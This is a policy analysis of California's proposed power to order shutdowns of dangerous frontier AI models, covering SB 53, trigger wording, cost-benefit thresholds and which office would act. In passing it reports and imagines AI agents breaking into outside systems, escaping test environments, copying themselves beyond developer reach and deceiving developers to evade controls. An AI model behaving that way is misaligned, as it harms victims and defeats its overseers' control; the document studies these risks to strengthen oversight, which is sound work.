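# California's proposed emergency power to shut down dangerous AI models

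## What the report recommends and where it stands

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report in which the state's Government Operations Agency recommends new laws for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Among other measures, it recommends an emergency power that would let state officials order a company to shut down an AI model that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. The company would have to obey at once and argue its case in court afterwards. California's AI safety law gives officials no such power now, and the Legislature would have to pass a law to create it.

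### Models, weights, agents and deployment

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. California law defines it as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Training is the automated process of running huge amounts of text and other data through a model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its output. The number of operations is a rough measure of ability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

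Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, and the copy works as well as the original.

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can search the web, write and run a program, and choose its next step based on the result, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A company can run thousands of agents from the same weights.

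Deployment means putting a model into use, and it takes two main forms. In a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can cut off access. Some developers instead release the weights for anyone to download. The model can then run on other people's machines, where the developer can't shut it down. Developers also use models inside the company, often before customers have access to them.

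### What state law requires now

The report would amend the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law relies mostly on disclosure, and its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Each must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, the statute's term for a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from a frontier model. According to the National Law Review, the company must review this framework every year. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report covering the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's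 oversight. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, a large developer must also comply with its framework.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If an incident presents an imminent threat, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If a large developer breaks these rules, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which the 2025 text capped at $1 million per violation.

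Nothing in SB 53 lets the state halt a model. Even if a developer promptly and truthfully reported to Cal OES that it had lost control of a model, Cal OES would have no authority under the act to make the company turn it off. The state can still go to court over harm already done. The week the report was released, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out.

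### How the report came about

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to submit recommendations on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to the state's AI safety laws. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order followed a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

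Newsom put four ideas to the agency:

- Large frontier developers would have to host independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are state-approved outside bodies that check a developer's safety measures, inside their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Developers would need independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that they already file, to standards that an IVO considers adequate.
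- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would check on an ongoing basis that it works.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to cover a range of loss-of-control events, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot readily stop it.

Newsom asked whether developers should have to build a means of stopping their models, but his order does not mention who could tell them to use it. The order did not require developers to build one, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* described the shutoff as something for experts to consider. The report addresses Newsom's question and goes further, to a state power to order a shutdown. Newsom had left room for that by asking for recommendations on "at least" the four subjects.

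The same order set deadlines for two laws Newsom signed earlier in September. SB 813 creates the framework for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to post the application rules for IVOs and 1 December 2027 to set up the registry. Much of the rest of the report assigns work to IVOs that the state has yet to approve.

On 23 September, less than eight weeks before the deadline, Newsom announced four expert advisers. Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, was the White House's first Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies legal and technical systems for governing AI. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, was a senior adviser to the United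 States AI Safety Institute. The official release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), attributes the report to the Government Operations Agency, which consulted the four experts and Cal OES, although news stories tend to credit the recommendations to the panel. Cal OES already receives the incident reports on which an emergency decision might depend.

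### The recommendations

Under the shutdown proposal, developers would have to keep a risk containment protocol, which is a tested plan for restricting or stopping a model at several levels, with the tools to carry it out. The state could issue a shutdown order, which would require a developer to stop a model immediately and would stay in force while a court reviewed it. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Khari Johnson of the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, whose story Lost Coast Outpost reprinted as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). For less urgent problems, the report proposes a corrective-action order, which would require a developer to fix a fault and which the developer could contest in court before it took effect.

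Most of the other recommendations concern inspection and disclosure. The published accounts list these:

- The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international standards, and companies would have to follow them.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models through every stage of training, development and deployment.
- The state would license IVOs and could revoke the license of any that failed to stay independent or technically expert.
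- The state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that AI companies no longer hired their own.
- Developers would report more kinds of safety incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones.
- Existing protections for AI whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.
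- The state would hold standby authority to cap automated AI research, including recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.
- A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors would help to fund CalCompute, a public computing initiative.

The idea of assigning auditors responds to a problem that auditors have described. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to be invited back.

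The report also recommends extending SB 53 to more companies. Under the current law, a developer with enormous spending but little revenue does not count as a large frontier developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party auditing, welcomed a recommendation that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to qualify a company, whatever its revenue. Its statement appears in *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of endorsements.

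Accounts of the research cap differ enough that they could mislead readers. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, calls the proposal a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's release describes it as a "power to cap", a standby power that would restrict nobody until an official used it.

### What has to happen next

The Legislature would have to pass a bill to enact the report's recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would probably decide whether to sign it. Members could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. California's constitution normally bars the Legislature from acting on a new bill for 30 days, and an ordinary statute passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. AVERI considers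 the normal calendar too slow and asked Newsom to call a special session or use powers he already has.

Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", together with safety standards, independent verification and full incident reporting. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would adjust further where the evidence called for it. In his statement, he did not specify who would give a shutdown order or what a court would do with it.

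The first bills were introduced on the day the session opened. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, from Attorney General Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, requires independent verification of monthly safety reports, and has the state's emergency services office adjust the limits every quarter.

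These bills follow the report most closely on self-improvement. It is less clear how closely they follow it on shutdown. The first half of the report's proposal is a legal duty to have a shutdown plan, which a legislature could adopt without giving any official the power to order a shutdown.

### Reception

The warmest responses came from AI safety groups. Jay Shooster, who directs Citizen Safe AI, said that Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if the proposals became law. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, singled out the authority to issue orders in emergencies and to require corrective action. Bullock gave the most informative endorsement of the shutdown section, having expected the kill-switch material to be "kind of silly / not useful" but found it useful on how such authorities should work. Bullock also noted that the report leaves the Legislature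 to decide who selects and pays the IVOs. The governor's office chose all these statements for publication, so they show what supporters like, but not how widely others share their view.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a friendly but limited response. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the conversation on issues such as the independent evaluation of models. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and former president of the Carnegie Endowment (Pho 2026, *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts to coax the world*). With Ziosi, he co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie study of how California is implementing SB 53.

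Anthropic had already told Newsom that it preferred an alternative to a shutdown order, so praise for independent evaluation should not be read as support for one. In a letter of 15 October, it proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model on seeing a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court's order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). In some respects this goes further than an emergency shutdown, since it could block a model that nobody outside the company has used. The main disagreement is over timing. The report would stop the model first, while Anthropic would have a judge decide before the model stops, which protects a developer from a mistaken official but leaves the model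 running while the case is argued.

In its letter, Anthropic also questioned the kill switch. It agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that requiring switches for whole models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance" (quoted in Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). The company argued that narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer, would be more effective. This objection has some force against a law that offers only an all-or-nothing switch, but less against the report, which came out a month later and recommends containment at several levels.

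OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October. According to Stanciuc, they backed shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Because companies would operate the controls themselves, OpenAI's support for them doesn't show whether it would accept a state order to use them.

Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, has presented the plan as a national model. He promoted it in Washington, where he accused President Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. He asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

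## What would trigger a shutdown order

According to published accounts that quote the report, the state would need a "credible reason" to think that a model poses an "imminent threat" of "a catastrophic risk or major loss-of-control event" before ordering a shutdown. The developer would also have to be unable or unwilling to address it ("cannot or will not"). One of these accounts is by Rick Findlay at Reclaim The Net, an advocacy site hostile to the plan. On the natural reading, all four conditions must hold at once. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, but the published accounts include no definitions of the other phrases, so when the state could issue an order would depend heavily on how the Legislature drafted them.

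### A "credible reason"

The "credible reason" condition determines how sure the state must be before it acts. The phrase is not a standard term in American law, so a court would have to place it among the standards judges already use. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard that allows police to briefly stop a person if they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. A search warrant requires probable cause, which the US Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. The Court has declined to define that as a percentage. Most civil trials use preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

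The closest match to the wording "credible reason" comes from immigration law. An asylum seeker at the border can pass a first screening by showing a "credible fear" of persecution, which Congress defined as a "significant possibility" of winning the full case. The bar is deliberately low because the screening only decides who gets a hearing. A shutdown order would also be provisional, and a court would review it afterwards, which supports reading "credible reason" the same way. But a judge might want more evidence for a shutdown order because, unlike the screening, it would stop a company's business.

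Another possible standard comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which protects employees who report a danger if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. Using this standard would give officials wording that is already in the act. But it would also let the state shut down a model on roughly the same evidence that protects an engineer who reports a danger, which seems too little by itself.

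It is harder to determine what the official must have a credible reason to believe. "Credible" usually describes a source or a piece of evidence, and a credible test result might show a 3% chance of disaster. That would fall far short if the state had to prove that disaster was more likely than not, but it might be enough if the state had to prove only that a serious chance existed. A bill that required a "preponderance of the evidence" without saying which of these the state must prove would leave the most important question open.

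### An "imminent threat"

American courts read "imminent" strictly in some fields and loosely in others. Under the First Amendment, a state can punish a speaker for inciting "imminent lawless action", and in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Supreme Court held that urging a crowd to break the law at some indefinite future time did not qualify. The Court read the word more loosely in an environmental case about contaminated soil, *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), where it said that the threat must exist now but the harm may come later.

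Whether an AI model poses an imminent threat can depend on which reading applies. Suppose a model can walk an amateur through making a nerve agent, but nobody is known to have tried. The threat is imminent under the environmental reading, because the model is already available, but not under the free-speech reading, because no attack is under way.

Federal mine-safety law defines imminent danger in a way that would work better here than either of those definitions. Under that law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before somebody can fix it. Applied to an AI model, this test would compare how soon the harm could occur with how long the slower remedies would take. The slower remedy in the report is the corrective-action order, so a threat would count as imminent if it could cause that harm before a developer's court challenge to such an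 order ended.

SB 53 already uses "imminent" in its 24-hour reporting rule, which applies to an incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The act does not define the word either. Reading it loosely does little harm when the only result is a report, but would do much more if the result were a shutdown, so the Legislature may not want the word to mean the same thing in both places.

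### "A catastrophic risk or major loss-of-control event"

"Catastrophic risk" is the one part of the test with a legal definition. Under the California Legislature's text it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

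- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The act excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that a model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

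The definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment, so a model can pose such a risk before any customer has used it. "Property" includes intangible property, so destroyed data would count towards the $1 billion threshold, although it is less clear whether lost sales would. "Single incident" could be hard to apply to AI agents. If ten thousand copies of one model each stole $200,000 from a different business, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue for months over whether that was one incident or ten thousand.

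The definition also fits awkwardly into the new test because a catastrophic risk is already a chance of harm. Read literally, an "imminent threat" of a catastrophic risk is a chance of a chance of harm. The intended meaning is presumably an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. A bill should say so, because otherwise a developer's lawyer could argue that the two phrases set separate requirements, and a state lawyer could argue that they lower the threshold to cover almost any danger that might soon become foreseeable.

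The phrase "major loss-of-control event" almost certainly widens the test for a shutdown order. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" already covers a model that evades its developer's control, but only if this could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The report joins the two phrases with "or", and courts try to avoid reading words in a statute as redundant, so they would probably take "major loss-of-control event" to include events below those thresholds.

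How far the proposal widens the test depends on what counts as a "major" loss-of-control event. The Governor of California's press release mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Any of these might be a loss-of-control event. If "major" meant only that the model reached somebody else's computers, the state could have had grounds to consider dozens of shutdowns this year. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape that hurts no one usually falls outside it. An exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

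There is a sensible case for allowing shutdown orders below the casualty thresholds. A model that has copied itself to servers its developer can't reach may not have hurt anyone yet, but by the time anyone can forecast 50 deaths, it may be too late to stop it. A statute could cover such cases by basing the definition of "major" on the control the developer has lost, such as the ability to find every running copy or cut off the model's access to outside systems, rather than on damage already done.

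### A developer that "cannot or will not address" it

This condition makes the shutdown order a last resort, because the state cannot issue one while the developer is dealing with the danger. Lost Coast Outpost mentions only companies that refuse to act, but the quoted wording also includes "cannot", so it covers a company that cooperates but is unable to deal with the danger.

Courts have interpreted similar wording in asylum cases, where an applicant who fled a criminal gang must show that the home government was unable or unwilling to control it. In *Madrigal v. Holder* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California faulted immigration officials for considering only whether Mexico was willing to control a drug cartel, not whether it was able to. By the same logic, a developer's good faith would not protect it from an order if its efforts were failing.

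"Cannot" makes sense only if "address" means something less than stopping the model altogether, because ordering a developer to stop a model it can't stop would achieve nothing. A company might be unable to repair a dangerous fault while the service runs but still be able to switch the service off. It may hesitate because the shutdown would be very expensive, or because its rivals would stay open. An order is useful in that case, and managers who want to stop but have to answer to shareholders might even welcome it.

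The published accounts do not specify how long the state must wait before concluding that a developer can't cope, or how good a response has to be. Under the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, the government may let the responsible company do the cleanup if it determines that the company will do it "properly and promptly". A bill could adopt the same two tests and require the official to give the developer a deadline for submitting a plan, even if it is only an hour or two away. Missing that deadline would itself be evidence that the developer can't cope.

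### Which developers and models the power would reach

Official descriptions differ on who is covered. The headline points of the Governor of California's release include "Baseline standards for all AI developers", while published quotations from the report refer to large frontier developers. The two can be reconciled, because the release uses "all" for the safety standards but only "companies" for shutdown. For the shutdown power, the narrower phrase is the better guide because it comes from the report itself.

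SB 53's $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, is easy to check and spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. The test misses laboratories that spend heavily and sell little. It also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that began selling its model in January would normally not be covered until the following year, however much it earned in the meantime.

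The report's suggested spending test would close most of that gap, though the published accounts do not give a dollar figure for it. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Without the spending test, a smaller company could report that it had lost control of a frontier model, and the state would have no power to order a shutdown.

Coverage depends on computing as well as money. The definition of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, which must be general-purpose and trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing each year. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one. A specialized system for designing proteins or viruses may need far less computing than a chatbot, and it would be excluded regardless of computing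 because it is not general-purpose.

Newsom made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The Legislature conceded the point when it passed SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in an online archive of AI laws, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

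The European Union's thresholds are lower than California's, and its regulators can directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. California has only a yearly review, in which the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature would have to act on its recommendations.

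Fixed thresholds make sense for most of SB 53 because a company has to know in advance whether it must publish a safety framework. Under the AGORA text, the department is to favor definitions that a developer can apply before training begins. That reason is much weaker for an emergency power, since a company doesn't need a year's notice that the state may stop it from causing mass casualties. The Legislature could limit the planning duties to large frontier developers and let a shutdown order apply to any developer whose model met the other conditions. Officials would then sometimes have to deal with a small company that had never prepared a way to comply.

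### Three invented cases

Suppose a customer sets an agent to work finding software flaws, and it breaks into forty companies without authorization. The developer notices within an hour, cancels the agent's access and starts shutting down its remaining copies. The state has a credible reason to believe that something is wrong, and the threat is more than imminent because the attack is under way. Whether it is a catastrophic risk depends on which companies were attacked. A break-in at a power utility, for example, could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack might be a major loss-of-control event whichever companies were involved. But the state could not issue a shutdown order, because the developer is addressing the threat. That seems right as long as the developer's work is going well. If copies were still appearing six hours later, the developer would have gone from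 "is addressing" the threat to "cannot" address it, but an official could not tell from the quoted wording when that change happened.

Suppose that criminals copy a frontier model's weights, run them on their own machines with the safety features removed, and announce that they will use the model against hospitals. This case fits the test's wording better than any other because the evidence is credible, the threat is imminent, the harm could be catastrophic, and the developer cannot address it. SB 53 also covers a developer's "storage" of a model. Yet a shutdown order would do almost nothing, because it would stop the developer's legitimate service while the stolen copy kept running. The test does not require that an order reduce the danger, but it should. With that requirement, the state could still act in the rarer cases where a shutdown would help, such as when the thieves are still copying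 the weights through the developer's own systems.

In the last case, an outside evaluator reports that a popular hosted model gives amateurs real help in making a biological weapon. The developer has read the same results but argues that the evaluator's volunteers were unusually skilled and that everything the model told them is in published papers. If it is right about the papers, SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information may apply, in which case there is no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. (It would be no defense that a rival's model gives the same answers, because the exclusion requires a source other than a foundation model.) The developer "will not" act, but only because it believes there is nothing to act on. Whether the state could order a shutdown then depends on how strong a credible reason must be and on which reading of "imminent" applies. A corrective-action order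 to block the disputed answers seems more suitable than a shutdown, unless there is evidence that someone is already trying to build the weapon.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

A simple calculation helps with the question of how much evidence is enough. Let C be the cost of a shutdown per day and d the number of days it lasts. Let L be the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens, and r the share of that loss that the shutdown would prevent. If p is the chance that the catastrophe happens in those days without an order, then the order costs C·d and prevents an expected loss of p·r·L. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

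p* = C·d / (r·L)

Above p*, stopping the model does more good than harm on average. Below it, the shutdown costs more than it saves.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough figure for C. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts that revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $185 million a day. If an order halts everything the company sells for ten days, the shutdown costs $1.85 billion. The ten days are only illustrative, because the length of court review is unsettled. The example also assumes that the order prevents 80% of the harm. The last column of the table shows the result if the order stops only products that earn a tenth of the revenue.

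| Size of the loss | Break-even probability, everything halted | Break-even probability, a tenth halted |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | none (the formula gives 231%) | 23% |
| $10 billion | 23% | 2.3% |
| $100 billion | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| $1 trillion | 0.23% | 0.023% |

Halting everything would cost more than $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for property damage, so it would not be justified even if a loss of that size were certain. The casualty threshold leads to much the same conclusion. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at more than $13 million when it weighs safety rules, which puts 51 deaths at about $700 million. Many people would reject valuing deaths this way, and a governor facing 51 of them certainly would. A threat that only just meets the statutory definition therefore calls for a narrow measure, such as stopping one product or one customer's agents.

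For very large losses, the break-even probability is far below any ordinary standard of proof. A 2.3% chance of a $100 billion loss is enough to justify a shutdown, so an official who waited until disaster was more likely than not would act much too late. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about leaded gasoline. It held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify action. A statute could apply the same principle to "credible reason" and require less certainty as the possible loss grows.

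A low threshold would produce many false alarms. If the state acted whenever the chance of harm was exactly 2.3%, about 42 of every 43 shutdowns would prevent nothing. Each would have been the right decision when the official made it, but hardly anyone would still agree after ten shutdowns.

The calculation also explains why the threat should be imminent. A ten-day shutdown can remove most of a danger concentrated in those ten days, but very little of one that continues at the same low level all year. For a steady danger, the cost and benefit of an order both grow in proportion to its length, so the length doesn't affect the break-even point, which is a daily chance of C/(r·L). For a $100 billion loss, that is about 0.23% a day, or a 57% chance over a year. The disputed bioweapon finding probably concerns a steady danger. Very few evaluators would put the yearly risk from one model near 57%,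 so halting the whole company would be hard to justify at that loss, while blocking a narrow class of biology answers would cost little and might well be worth it. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the break-even chance for a full halt falls to about 0.8% a year, which makes a halt easier to justify.

If a model's weights have been stolen, the case for a shutdown depends mainly on r, the share of the loss that shutting down the developer's service would prevent. If that share is only 5% of a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability rises from 2.3% to 37%. If the shutdown would prevent none of the loss, it would not break even at any probability.

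Revenue is only a rough stand-in for what a shutdown would cost society. It overstates the cost by including money that customers would take to a rival, which is a loss to Anthropic but not to the public, and by ignoring the computing costs the company would save while its models were idle. But customers generally value a service at more than they pay for it, and a hospital or bank that had built its systems around the model could lose many times its subscription in a single day. Revenue also leaves out the company's own use of its models for research. The true cost of a sudden halt is probably higher than the revenue, because customers would have no time to switch, but nobody has measured it. Estimates of p and L would be even less reliable. An official could easily be wrong by a factor of ten on either, so the formula is better for ruling out bad decisions than for making close ones.

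### Vague triggers and fixed ones

Critics object that the wording requires officials to make a judgment without telling them how. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned post by the Bureau of AI, says terms such as "emergency" are "standards of judgment, not measurements" and warns that whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure. The post relied on summaries of the proposal, so it does not assess the report's full wording, but its criticism also applies to the quoted test.

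A vague trigger could lead officials to misuse the power or never use it at all. An official might use a loose test to punish a company that had annoyed the governor, or stop a model to look decisive after bad headlines. But an official who has to halt a $185-million-a-day business on the strength of a "credible reason", knowing that the threat will most likely come to nothing, has a strong incentive to put off the decision by asking for another test. This second failure seems to me no less serious than the first, and it would attract less attention because there would be no order to hold a hearing about.

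The usual remedy is a list of observable events. The Bureau of AI suggests that companies write down signals for their own escalation plans, such as a model acting outside its test environment or producing deceptive output. Those signals would be far too sensitive as legal triggers for a shutdown, because the governor's office already counts dozens of escapes. A list can also be too narrow. It can include only dangers that people have already thought of, so a developer could comply with every item while its model did something new and terrible. The 10^26 threshold shows how quickly a precise number can become a poor measure of the danger it was meant to track.

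A statute could combine the two by keeping a general test and adding a short list of events that create a presumption in favor of an order, such as a developer's admission that it can't locate all the running copies of a model. The developer could rebut the presumption, and the state could still act on a danger outside the list if it explained why. In either case, the statute could require the official to record, before signing, a rough estimate of the probability and size of the loss and the share of it that the order would prevent. These estimates would often be poor, but they would make it harder to stop a company out of spite, and they would give a cautious official something to cite in defense of the order if the catastrophe did not happen. The quoted trigger is not yet clear enough to meet the standard in Newsom's 2024 veto message, which the California Assembly analysis quotes, that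 consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

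## Who would give the order, and on what information

The published accounts do not say who would sign a shutdown order. The Governor of California's release gives the power to "the state", and Lost Coast Outpost refers to "state officials". A statute would have to name an office, at least so that a developer's staff know whose orders to obey. Four existing offices could plausibly do the job, and the Legislature could also create a new one.

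### The candidates

| Office | Power it has now | Technical staff | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Proclaim an emergency and issue orders under it | Relies on state agencies | Hours | Elected |
| Cal OES | Receive and review incident reports | Cybersecurity analysts | Hours; staffed day and night | Director serves the governor |
| Government Operations Agency | Set rules for AI auditors and IVOs | Department of Technology | No emergency role | Secretary serves the governor |
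| Attorney general | Investigate, sue, ask a judge for an order | Mainly lawyers and investigators | A day or more, through a court | Elected separately |
| New commission | None until a law creates it | Depends on the law | Slow, unless one person can act for it | Depends on how members win and lose their seats |

The governor may already be able to order a shutdown. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people and property in the state face "extreme peril" likely to be more than any one city or county can handle. The act lists epidemics, floods and cyberterrorism as examples, but other causes can qualify. A proclamation lets the governor use the state's police power, its general authority to protect health and safety, throughout the affected area. Newsom relied on the act to order Californians to stay at home in March 2020 because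 of COVID-19. A state appeals court confirmed in 2021 that the act allows a governor to issue orders with the force of law during an emergency.

Nobody has used the act on an AI model, and a loss-of-control event that has hurt no one is hard to describe as extreme peril. Disobeying an emergency order is a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $1,000, though the possibility of six months in jail might matter more to an executive. AVERI may have had the act in mind when it urged Newsom to use powers he already has. A power written for this purpose would still be easier to defend, because the Legislature would have decided in advance that this kind of danger justifies this kind of order.

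The attorney general can already ask a judge to stop a model. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. In an urgent case, a California judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. Bonta filed the OpenAI suit on 16 November, months after the July attack at its center. That delay shows how long it can take to build a case when a company resists giving information, though it isn't a fair measure of how fast his office could move in an emergency.

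The governor can't dismiss the attorney general, which makes the office the most independent of the four. But it is still political. Becerra, the governor-elect, used to hold it, and Bonta is backing a bill to limit the same companies he investigates. An attorney general who could order shutdowns would have enormous leverage in any lawsuit against an AI company. Even a justified order against OpenAI would look like a litigation tactic while the state's suit was pending.

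Cal OES is the most practical choice. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure portal at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's filing guide, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, so its staff are used to acting on incomplete information. It has also begun to gain expertise in AI policy with the arrival of Michael Chen, who previously worked on the Carnegie study with Ziosi. However, SB 53 doesn't give the office any power to issue orders to developers.

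The Government Operations Agency knows the proposal best because it wrote the report, but it is a poor choice to carry it out. Most of its departments handle matters such as state purchasing, personnel and tax collection. It will also set the rules for IVOs, so ordering a shutdown could mean admitting that an IVO it had approved missed something.

Initiative 25-0034, a proposed California ballot measure, shows what a new regulator might look like. The Attorney General of California's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), describes a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. Companies would have to send it safety plans covering harms ranging from job losses to loss of human control, and notify it before expanding a system's capabilities. That notice could give the commission earlier warning than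 SB 53, which lets a developer wait until the day it deploys a new model to publish its transparency report.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reviewed the measure in January in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). It said the commission would be an independent state entity with authority over companies that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain thresholds of scale. Defining coverage this way would avoid some of the problems with SB 53's revenue test.

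A commission could build a staff that worked only on AI, and fixed terms would protect its members from an angry governor. But seven people are too many for a decision that may have to be made within hours. California's open-meeting law normally requires state boards to announce meetings ten days in advance, with narrow exceptions for emergencies. The commission would therefore need to let its chair or chief executive give the first order, which would remove much of the benefit of having seven members. It would also need time to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

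For the next few years, Cal OES looks like the best agency to make the first decision. The main objection is that its director serves at the governor's pleasure, and a governor could have political reasons to want an order or to fear one. A governor may have national ambitions, and California's budget depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. A statute could let the director order a shutdown that lapses after a day or two unless the governor confirms it in writing. The director could then act when the governor could not be reached, but the governor could not leave the responsibility with a subordinate for long. The attorney general would have to defend the order in court, and would be better placed to do so having had no part in the decision.

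### What developers have to report now

Whoever holds the power will depend on information from developers, and SB 53 requires them to provide very little. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and the requirement covers only critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident the act lists require that someone has already been harmed, and the exception is a model deceiving its developer. Even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

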